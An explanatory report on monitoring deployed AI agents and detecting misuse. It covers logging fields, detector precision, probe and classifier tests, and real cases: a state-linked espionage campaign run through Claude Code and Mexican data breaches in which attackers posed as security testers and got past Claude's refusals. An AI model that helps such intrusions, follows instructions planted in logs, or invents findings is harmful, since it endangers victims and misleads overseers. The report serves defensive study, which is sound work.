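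Tool calls matter most to the retailer, because its objectives for records and refunds concern what the agent does. It should record every call with its arguments, result and permission decision, and watch refused calls as closely as successful ones. If the database refuses the agent's request for a record unrelated to the email, someone has probably manipulated the model and been stopped only by that refusal. For agents that write code, Megas and colleagues suggest watching for unexpected file changes, API calls and newly created programs. Monitoring tool calls is weak against a fraudster who stays within the rules, since each of his 95-euro refunds is a permitted call.

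The retailer also needs a history of model versions, prompts and tool settings, with the time of each change and the person who made it. The history can show that someone deleted a sentence from the system prompt, but not that the model company changed the model while keeping the same name. The retailer can catch some of these unannounced changes by sending the same twenty test messages every morning and comparing the answers.

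Data pipelines bring in the material a system learns from or uses to answer questions. For the retailer, this is mainly the folder of policy documents. The retailer can record who edited each document and keep a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. If an attacker alters the returns policy so that customers needn't send anything back, the file will no longer match its saved fingerprint. But a fingerprint can't show that an authorised editor typed in something false. A company that trains models needs more history, and Megas and colleagues include the dataset version, training date and settings used.

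Suppliers provide some signals about themselves, such as security notices and new software versions. The retailer can collect others, such as failed requests or a library that suddenly contacts an unknown server, which may mean that an attacker has tampered with the library. A model service can be available and secure and still answer differently from last week, so Megas and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that the methods for monitoring AI providers are the same as for other providers. A customer also can't see a break-in that the supplier hasn't noticed or hasn't disclosed.

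Infrastructure and weights are mainly the model company's concern. It can log every read of the weight files and the amount of data leaving its network. This would expose a thief who copies the weights quickly, but a slower one can stay below the alarm threshold. If the weights take up one terabyte and the alarm sounds at 100 gigabytes a day, someone who copies 5 gigabytes a day has all of them after 200 days without setting it off. The retailer has no weights to guard, but it should watch the servers that hold its keys and logs.

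Finally, the retailer can count messages, model calls and tokens per sender and per hour. These counts take few resources to collect and contain no message text. They can reveal a flood of messages, a stolen API key or someone sending thousands of questions to copy a model. They won't reveal a single successful attack email, and an attacker with several hundred addresses can keep the count for each one low.

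### One refund, field by field

These layers are much more useful if an investigator can connect them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the records that software produces. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end, and all the spans from one job share a trace ID. Ordinary tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for running an agent, so the project's conventions for generative AI add new span types (Greptime, 2026).

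The conventions may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. The field names below come from the spring 2026 text, and the retailer should note which version it uses.

Suppose that on Tuesday, 1 December 2026, the fraudster from the previous section sends his first ten complaints. The table shows the record of the fourth refund, which combines two linked spans. The span for the agent's run follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, and the span for the refund follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The retailer added the fields that begin with "shop", and all the values are invented.

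| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| trace ID | 7c1e09b4 (shortened) | Links everything the agent did with this email |
| start and end | 09:14:07.2 to 09:14:07.6 UTC | When the refund tool ran |
| gen_ai.agent.name | customer-mail | Which agent acted |
| gen_ai.agent.version | 2026-11-12 | Which build of the agent |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | conv_88213 | The exchange of emails with this customer |
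| gen_ai.provider.name | model-company | Who supplied the model |
| gen_ai.request.model | model-4 | The model that the retailer asked for |
| gen_ai.response.model | model-4-1130 | The model that answered |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | 2310 | Length of the text the model read |
| gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | 240 | Length of the text it wrote |
| gen_ai.operation.name | execute_tool | The kind of operation |
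| gen_ai.tool.name | issue_refund | The tool |
| gen_ai.tool.type | function | The model chose the values; the retailer's software ran the tool |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | call_5519 | The number of this call |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | order 48213; 95.00 EUR; "damaged" | What the model requested |
| gen_ai.tool.call.result | paid; reference P-70931 | What the payment system answered |
| error.type | absent | The tool reported no error |
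| shop.prompt.version | 17 | The system prompt in force |
| shop.customer.code | c_9f2a | A code in place of the customer's name |
| shop.customer.login | none | The sender had not logged in |
| shop.input.reference | mail-store/2026-12-01/0412 | Where the email itself is |
| shop.policy.decision | allowed, under 100 EUR | The payment system's check |
| shop.refunds.today | 380.00 EUR | The day's total, including this refund |
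| shop.approver | none required | The employee who approved it, if any |

The next morning, finance asks why so much money went to new customers. The investigator can proceed as follows:

1. She searches the results for payment reference P-70931 and finds this record.
2. The trace ID brings up the rest of the run. The agent read the email, fetched order 48213, issued the refund and sent a reply. It opened no other customer's record, so this run leaked no addresses.
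3. She follows the reference to the email. It contains no hidden instructions, only a complaint about a smashed parcel and one oddly worded sentence about the returns policy.
4. She searches the other emails for that sentence and finds it in nine more refunds from the same day, all to accounts less than a week old. She also finds it in six emails from November, which the agent refused.
5. She compares the versions. The prompt has not changed since 12 November, and the retailer has requested "model-4" throughout. But the model that answers has been "model-4-1130" only since Monday.
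6. She compares the log with the payment provider's own statement. If the statement listed an eleventh refund, someone would have used the payment key without going through the agent.

The fifth step suggests that the new model is easier to persuade, but six refusals are weak evidence when outputs vary. If the model company still offers the old version, she can send each of the ten emails to both versions twenty times, with the refund tool disconnected. If, for example, the old version requests a refund in 4 of 200 trials and the new one in 150, the retailer should return to the old version and send the emails to the model company.

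She can't determine from the log whether order 48213 really arrived broken; she would need to see a photograph or ask the courier. She also can't determine from it why the model treated the complaint as true, because any reason the agent wrote down may be misleading.

With the default settings, she could not have completed the first step. OpenTelemetry advises makers of logging software to leave out prompts and outputs unless the user asks for them, because they are sensitive and often large. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional. A default log would therefore show that a refund took place but omit the amount, the order, the payment reference and the email. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference in the span. The example record handles the email this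 way.

Many companies also save money by keeping only a random sample of spans. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but it can miss fraudulent refunds. If the retailer kept one span in ten, the chance that it kept none of the ten fraudulent refunds would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. It should keep the span for every tool call that moves money or opens a record.

### From objectives to signals

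The retailer now has far more data than anyone will read. It can use its three objectives to decide what to watch. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the number of false alarms they cause depends on the detectors' accuracy.

| Objective | Signal | Threshold | Owner | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records: email alone releases none | Database releases without a matching login and confirmation | Any | Head of customer data | Cut off the agent's access to the database and preserve the logs |
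| Records | Drafts with an address from another customer's record | Any | Head of customer data | Hold the draft and read the sender's other messages |
| Refunds: at most 1,000 euros a day without approval | The payment provider's statement, compared with the log | A total above 1,000 euros, or any payment missing from the log | Head of finance | Switch off the refund tool and replace its key |
| Refunds | Refunds to accounts less than 30 days old | Five in a day | Head of finance | Require approval for new accounts and read the five emails |
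| Replies: within four working hours, even in a flood | Customers with open orders who have waited over three hours | More than 5 per cent | Head of customer service | Answer known customers first |
| Replies | Share of the day's model calls already used | Half by 10 a.m. | Head of customer service | Limit the number of messages per sender |
| All three | Difference between the running model, prompt or tools and the tested ones | Any | Engineer on duty | Return to the tested version, or have an employee approve refunds until the tests are complete |

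The weekly check of refunds remains the measure of success, and these signals give earlier warning. The rule on new accounts would have alerted the head of finance at the fraudster's fifth refund, after a loss of 475 euros instead of 6,650.

An objective with no row in such a table is unmonitored. The table can also reveal a missing objective. Suppose the mail system blocks the agent's attempts to write to people who never contacted the shop. Those blocked attempts strongly suggest that someone is trying to send phishing messages, but the retailer has no objective on misuse. It should add one so that someone is responsible for responding to them.

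Conversely, a signal that serves no objective may not be worth collecting. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops raised the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. For instance, average reply length and customers' apparent mood are easy to chart, but the retailer could drop both without weakening any of its three objectives. Some fields, such as the location of the original email, never set off an alarm but are worth keeping because an investigation would stall without them. The retailer should note that purpose next to the field so that someone can later decide whether it still holds.

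### The risks of keeping logs

Storage costs the retailer almost nothing. If it receives 2,000 emails a day and keeps 20 kilobytes of text for each, a year of logs takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Employees' time costs far more. Holding the text can also be expensive, because customers write about illnesses, divorces and debts when they explain why a parcel matters, and some paste in passwords.

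A store of such messages attracts thieves. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. The retailer should keep message text separate from the records of actions, remove passwords and card numbers before storage, let only a few named people read the text, and log who reads it.

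An attacker who controls the agent can hide the attack if the agent's account can alter or delete log records, so that account should only be able to add entries. If the retailer has a language model search the logs for attacks, that model will read the attacker's words, which may include instructions addressed to it. Its only tool should be one that raises an alarm, and the absence of an alarm shouldn't count as proof that nothing happened.

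Courts can demand logs too. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Users who had nothing to do with the dispute could no longer rely on the delete button. If the retailer goes bankrupt, its administrator may try to sell the customer data along with the rest of the business. Deleting the text beforehand is the only reliable protection against both.

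### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The recorded events must help people recognise dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

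These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Under the "Digital Omnibus" amendments, which Parliament and Council agreed on in May 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

An agent that answers customers and refunds parcels is not on the Annex III list, so the retailer has no logging duty under these articles. If the agent also began sorting job applications or deciding which customers may pay in instalments, the retailer would probably be running a high-risk system and would need logs that meet Article 12.

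The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the retailer's logs in any case. Under its principle of data minimisation, an organisation may hold only the personal data its purpose requires, and only for as long as necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't override this, because both articles make an exception where data protection law provides otherwise. Article 12 also doesn't require the full text of every conversation, so an operator can often satisfy both laws by keeping records of actions for a long time but deleting message text soon.

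The retailer might keep the record in the table for a year, and the emails for 60 days or for as long as an investigation needs them, if that is longer. It has to keep the emails for longer than it usually takes to discover a fraud. If the payment provider reports disputed refunds after about six weeks, a retailer with a 30-day limit would delete the emails before it learned of the dispute.

Contracts with the model company raise a similar conflict. Some customers negotiate "zero retention", which requires the model company to delete prompts and outputs as soon as it answers. This removes one copy that thieves or courts could obtain, and the 2025 order to OpenAI did not cover API customers with such contracts. But the model company can't look back for the ten similar complaints or help trace an attack. It can still run automatic checks while it handles each request. A retailer with such a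 contract needs complete logs of its own. It also needs its customers' permission, or another legal basis, to pass on suspicious messages.

### Seeing patterns without reading conversations

Much monitoring doesn't require anyone to read what customers wrote. Counts of refunds, refused tool calls and messages per hour contain no text. The customer code in the example record lets an investigator connect one person's refunds without seeing a name, provided someone else holds the key that turns codes back into names. Records with these codes are still personal data. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, times and details of activity can identify people even when an identifier reveals nothing by itself. Anyone with access to the order system could also identify the customer immediately from the order number.

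Other methods summarise the text. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use its models. A model summarises each conversation, the software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group without personal details. Clio discards groups that are too small. An analyst can see that many people asked for help with, say, tax forms, but not who they were. The retailer could use the same approach to learn that complaints about smashed parcels have doubled.

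Clio's makers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail, and they say that the tool can't determine what a user intended. If the retailer protects privacy by leaving groups of fewer than 20 messages out of its daily summary, the fraudster's ten complaints a day never appear in it. A weekly summary would include all 70, but by then he would have nearly all his money. The retailer could use summaries to find slow changes and unfamiliar kinds of request, and use software to check every refund against the rules in the table. Employees would then need to open an email only when an alarm gives them a reason to, and the log of who read what would show whether they keep to that.

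## How reliably can monitoring detect attacks and misuse?

If the retailer's employees open a customer's email only after an alarm, the retailer needs to know how often its alarms are right and how many attacks trigger no alarm. A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags as suspicious, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are caused by attacks. Companies that sell detectors tend to quote the first two figures, but precision determines how many innocent customers' emails the staff read for every attack they find.

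### How the detectors work

The simplest detector is a fixed rule, such as the retailer's alarm for five refunds in a day to accounts less than 30 days old. A rule costs almost nothing to run, and an employee can see at once why it fired. But it detects only what its author anticipated, so a fraudster with older accounts never triggers this one. Rules that recognise known attack software also go out of date faster than they used to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that had automated the process of rebuilding its malware whenever a security product recognised it.

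A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score text, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two that Anthropic researchers trained from a "constitution", a written description of which kinds of content are harmful and which are allowed. A language model generated the training examples, so the researchers could respond to a new threat by amending the constitution and generating new data. One classifier checked what users typed, and the other checked the model's answer as it was written and could stop it midway. This approach requires running one or two extra models on all the text. Because each classifier judged only one side of the conversation, the system could miss exchanges that look harmful only when both sides are read together.

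A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe's makers collect activations from harmful and harmless conversations and fit a small formula that separates them. The simplest formula multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the added computation at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one open model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Probes are prone to fail on text unlike their training examples, and only the model company can run one.

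A second model can review each conversation by checking it against a written policy. Developers can change the policy in minutes because they don't have to retrain the model. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewing everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost, and each review also delays the agent's next step. A reviewer can also miss a destructive request that is presented as routine work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated session in which the user describes destroying billing data as tidying up an old system. The reviewer, Kimi K3, flagged neither the request nor the agent's commands.

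Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. It models normal behaviour, such as how many records the retailer's agent opens per email, and flags large departures from it. This takes little computing power, but staff have to spend time on false alarms, since a product recall, the Christmas season and a new model version all look abnormal. An attacker who works slowly, or inside somebody else's ordinary traffic, looks normal. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen API keys, and Anthropic found that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

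Decoy data gives a much clearer signal. The retailer can add a fake customer record to its database and set an alarm for any lookup of it. The fake customer has no orders and never contacts the retailer, so no legitimate task requires the record. Almost every alarm therefore deserves an investigation, except those set off by the retailer's own programs, such as a nightly backup that reads every record. A decoy takes perhaps an hour to set up, but it works only if the attacker reads it. It would probably expose a thief who copies the whole database, but not the woman's former partner, who wants one real address.

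### Why most alarms are false

A detector that does well in a test can produce almost nothing but false alarms in use, because real attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this point to systems that monitor computer networks for break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring the base rate, which is how common attacks are among all events. Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how well these systems can perform. A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

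Suppose an AI company handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 20 are hostile. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. That gives 19 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of about 0.2 per cent. Staff would have to read more than 500 flagged sessions on average to find each attack.

In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

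precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When the share of sessions that are attacks (*b*) is tiny, false alarms far outnumber true ones. Raising the detection rate (*d*) from 95 to 100 per cent would add one true alarm a day and leave the precision at about 0.2 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate (*f*) would have to fall to about 0.002 per cent, or one in 50,000 harmless sessions.

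Few detectors come near that, so companies often add a second, slower and more accurate detector that examines only what the first has flagged. Suppose the second detector keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 19 | about 10,000 | about 0.2% | 95% |
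| Both stages | about 17 | about 100 | about 15% | about 86% |

Staff now have fewer than 120 conversations to read, a day's work for a small team. In exchange, the company misses about two more attacks a day.

The calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, so that the second is as accurate on sessions flagged by the first as on any others. This is optimistic about false alarms, because the harmless sessions that the first stage wrongly flags are mostly difficult ones, such as a student asking how a famous break-in worked, and the second stage may well flag them too. If it flagged 10 per cent of them, 1,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be under 2 per cent. The second stage might do better than assumed on real attacks, because the ones that the first stage catches may be easier to detect.

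Two detectors that work differently are more likely to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers gave more similar scores to attempted attacks than a probe and a separate classifier did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

The retailer has an easier problem than the model company. On the day when the fraudster sends ten complaints among 2,000 emails, a detector with the same rates raises about 9 or 10 true alarms and 20 false ones, so nearly a third are real. On a quiet day, it raises only the 20 false alarms. The base rate can also change for everyone at once. Alfano and colleagues describe a general increase in cyber attacks in October 2026, after AI models had found critical flaws in widely used software. If hostile sessions at the model company rose tenfold, the first stage's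 precision would rise from about 0.2 to about 2 per cent with no change to the detector. Precision measured at one company or in one year is therefore a poor guide to precision in another.

### What laboratory tests have measured

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised computing costs by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tried to reduce both figures. They compared four designs by paying people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. The testers used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one approach produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

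| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 |
| A probe, then a combined probe and classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

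In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an approach that worked on all eight questions against the last design. The cost saving is large enough to be convincing, but the robustness ranking is less so because it depends on very few discoveries. Testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time if the last design were as weak as the third, and about one time in nine if it were as weak as the first. The bounties and questions also changed between rounds. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

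Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the harder task of distinguishing requests for help with cyber attacks from the many similar requests by people who defend systems or write ordinary code. They trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested the probes on other kinds of prompt, including very long ones. The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a reviewer.

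| Detector | False alarms: ordinary short prompts | False alarms: harmless security questions | Missed: short attacks | Missed: very long attacks | Missed: attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe that learns which tokens to weight | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Probe that takes the highest score from short windows | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
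| Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The first probe caught about 86 per cent of attacks in short prompts but missed nearly all of those in long prompts, so a company that tested it only on short prompts would have overestimated it. The probe averages over the whole prompt, and a few harmful sentences among hundreds of thousands of tokens barely change the average. The third probe avoids this problem by averaging over ten tokens at a time and keeping the highest result. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

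The third probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the 8 per cent of prompts where the probe was least certain. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their overall score counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are so rare. A company that cared more about missed attacks might choose a different probe from the same table. Many detectors perform worse in tests when attackers adapt to them.

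An agent's session may contain hours of ordinary work and one harmful step, so a useful monitor has to find that step. Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI built a probe to do this on the company's model Beam. The probe keeps a running memory of the session and updates its score at every token. The researchers had a language model divide recorded sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and label each chunk as harmful or harmless. The test set had 6,282 sessions, with about 25,000 harmful and 92,000 harmless chunks.

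With a threshold meant to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of the harmful chunks and flagged 5.4 per cent of the harmless sessions. Kimi K3, set to the same limit, caught 72.7 per cent of the harmful chunks. The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The same labelling process produced the probe's training data and the test labels, so the probe may score higher by reproducing the labelling model's mistakes. The test also excludes every chunk that the labelling process could not settle, and these are probably the hardest.

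Nearly half the sessions in the test contained something harmful. At a realistic base rate, harmful sessions would be much rarer, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. In the example of a million sessions a day, flagging 5.4 per cent of the harmless ones would produce about 54,000 false alarms. The probe did better on a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, flagging 0.56 per cent. That rate would still produce about 5,600 false alarms a day, so even if the probe caught all 20 hostile sessions, its precision would be only about 0.4 per cent.

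Three language models that reviewed whole coding sessions flagged between zero and three of the 3,217 sessions. Even for the model that flagged none, the upper bound on the false positive rate is about 0.12 per cent, or up to 1,200 false alarms a day. A reviewer that waits until the session ends also can't stop the harmful step, whereas the probe can, and it slows Beam only slightly. Running the probe on a dedicated extra processor reduced Beam's output by 0.6 per cent with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on the existing four processors reduced output by 4.8 per cent and lengthened the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

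These results suggest checking everything with a probe and using a language model to check whatever the probe flags. The retailer can ask its model company whether a probe is running, which kinds of harm it covers, and who reviews the alarms. The published tests cover weapons and hacking, and there is no reason to expect a probe for those to flag a false complaint about a broken parcel.

### What live traffic can show

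A company can count its alarms on live traffic but can't calculate its detection rate, because nobody knows how many attacks there are. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final design in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent, which is 500 flags per million requests. If 20 of those million requests were harmful and the system caught them all, only 4 per cent of its flags would be correct.

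Most of the fall in refusals, from 0.38 per cent in 2025 to 0.05 per cent, came before the last design. The researchers' own rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073 per cent of production traffic, and the two-classifier cascade flagged 0.036 per cent. The last design's main advantage is that it needs about an eighth as much computation as the cascade. Google also uses probes in the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed these probes, but the error rates above come from prepared datasets.

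Model companies also publish what they catch. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. The bans show that monitoring catches real offenders, but they don't show how many others there were, and a rise in the number could mean either more misuse or better detection. Some discoveries start outside the company. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, it first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

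### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known success of monitoring began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in its programming agent, Claude Code. On 13 November, the company published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

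The group had built software that divided each break-in into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it.

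Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. At its peak, Claude was handling thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have typed. Anthropic's public summary originally said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day. A detector that judged one message at a time would have had little evidence to use, but the volume and persistence were visible across the accounts as a whole. The company doesn't say which detector flagged the activity.

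Investigators then took ten days to map the campaign. They banned accounts as they found them, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. They also used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved.

By the time of the discovery, the group had already broken into a handful of its targets. Claude had collected passwords, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value. In one documented operation, it also created a hidden account that the group could use to return. There is evidence that the group passed its access to other teams, and banning Claude accounts would not have removed the intruders from the victims' networks. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed. Claude's errors hindered the group somewhat, because it sometimes invented findings or reported passwords that didn't work.

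Outsiders disputed several points, many of which appear in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations recognise the same intruder. He added that existing tools could already carry out and detect everything Anthropic described. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that without these indicators, other organisations could not tell whether they too were victims. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with partners.

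Critics also questioned how much the AI had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in. Klein agreed that building the software had taken skilled human work, and estimated that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. These objections concern what the AI added and how useful the disclosure was, more than whether Anthropic had found real intrusions.

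Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state with its own AI models would use an American company's closely watched service, and concluded that the group wanted publicity. If she is right, the case shows that monitoring can find an attacker who makes little effort to hide, which is much easier than finding one who tries to. Her theory is speculative, but without a start date for the campaign there is little evidence against it.

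### The Mexican breaches of 2025–26

A few months later, another attacker used Claude against government agencies, and an outside company found the evidence. Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026) reports that the Israeli security start-up Gambit Security was searching the internet for traces of hackers when it found long conversations between the attacker and Claude. Gambit says the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

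Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) dates the campaign from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and counts nine compromised agencies. Material from the attacker's servers shows that 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. No comparable record of the 2025 campaign is public. Even with the server material, accounts differ on who was responsible. Check Point Research describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* describes a small group.

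The attacker claimed to be looking for security flaws for a reward, as many organisations invite people to do. Claude objected when asked to delete logs and refused some later requests, but the attacker eventually got past its safeguards. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned accounts and said its models had refused the attacker's requests, but Gambit says ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the networks.

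Bloomberg mentions no alarm at Anthropic before Gambit's approach. If there was none, the 34 sessions are a reason to be wary of average detection rates. A monitor with only a 10 per cent chance of catching each session independently would have had about a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁴) of catching at least one of the 34. Missing them all would suggest a common cause, such as a way of working that the monitor didn't recognise in any session. If there was an alarm, nobody acted on it in time. Claude's refusals were another possible signal, since a monitor could count them for each account, as the retailer can count refused tool calls.

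Gambit had a commercial interest in the story, because it announced $61 million in funding on the same day. Several of the agencies also dispute its account. Mexico's tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, the electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems.

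### What silence is worth

Even if the tax authority's statement is true, it may be weak evidence that nobody broke in. Logs can also look clean when an intruder uses a real employee's password or deletes the relevant entries. Gambit says the stolen data included government employees' credentials, and the attacker had asked Claude for help deleting logs.

The value of silence depends on the detection rate. Suppose the retailer's head of customer data thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone stole records last month. Call this chance *p*, and again let *d* be the detection rate. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance of a theft after a month without an alarm is

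*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If her detectors catch 95 per cent of such thefts, a month without alerts lowers the chance of a theft from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If they catch half, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and if they catch one in ten, to about 9 per cent. She can't learn the detection rate, *d*, from the lack of alerts, and she can't substitute a result such as 93.1 per cent from someone else's test, because the attacks, logs and staff were different.

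### Testing with planted events

She can estimate *d* by planting attacks of her own and counting how many her colleagues find. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and finance does the same when it adds invented refund claims to its weekly check. The retailer can test the whole system this way by sending the agent false complaints, looking up a decoy customer, and planting a delivery note with instructions to open somebody else's record.

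Suppose the retailer plants 40 such events over three months, without telling the employees who handle alarms which ones they are.

| What happened to the event | Number |
|---|---|
| The logs contain no trace of it | 2 |
| The logs contain it, but no detector raised an alarm | 8 |
| A detector raised an alarm, but an employee closed it as harmless | 5 |
| An employee recognised it and acted | 25 |

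The detectors raised an alarm for 30 of the 40 events, or 75 per cent, but the retailer caught only 25, or about 63 per cent. A test of the detectors alone would have missed this difference. The breakdown also shows where to spend money. A better classifier might catch some of the eight, but catching the five would require fewer false alarms or better training, and catching the two would require repairing the logging. The retailer should also record how long each response took, because an alarm read after a theft is too late to stop it.

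Forty events give only a rough detection rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 47 to 76 per cent. The retailer can still use the rate to estimate how many attacks it misses. If employees found five real attacks in the same three months, the best estimate of the true total is 5 / 0.625, or eight, so about three went unnoticed.

That estimate assumes that real attacks are as easy to find as planted ones, but real attacks are probably harder to find. Whoever invents the planted events tends to choose attacks that the company already has in mind, so someone who didn't write the detection rules should invent them, ideally with help from an outside tester. Events copied from real incidents are better still. Once the engineers have tuned a detector to a set of planted events, the retailer needs a new set, because the old one measures only whether the tuning worked.

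Planted events also carry risks. Planted refunds should go to an account the retailer controls, and planted records should belong to invented customers. One person outside the security team needs a complete list of them, so that the team can find out within minutes whether an alarm is part of the test. Otherwise employees may start to dismiss real attacks as exercises.

Model companies can test a new monitor more cheaply by replaying recorded attacks through it. Alfano and colleagues did this with attacks on Beam by an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Without monitoring, 8.27 per cent of attempts succeeded. When they counted a success as blocked if their probe flagged it by the end of the response, the rate fell to 0.56 per cent, a reduction of about 93 per cent. But the attacker had achieved 77 of its 88 harmful goals before monitoring, and for 16 of those 77, the probe missed at least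 one successful attempt.

The first result matters to a company that wants to know how much misuse it prevents overall. The second better reflects the position of an attacker with one goal and plenty of time, who needs only one route that works. The replay was also an easier test for the probe than a live attack would be, because the attacker had received no feedback from the probe. No employee had to read an alarm, so the replay did not test how well staff would handle one.

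## How often should checks be made, and what should regular reports say?

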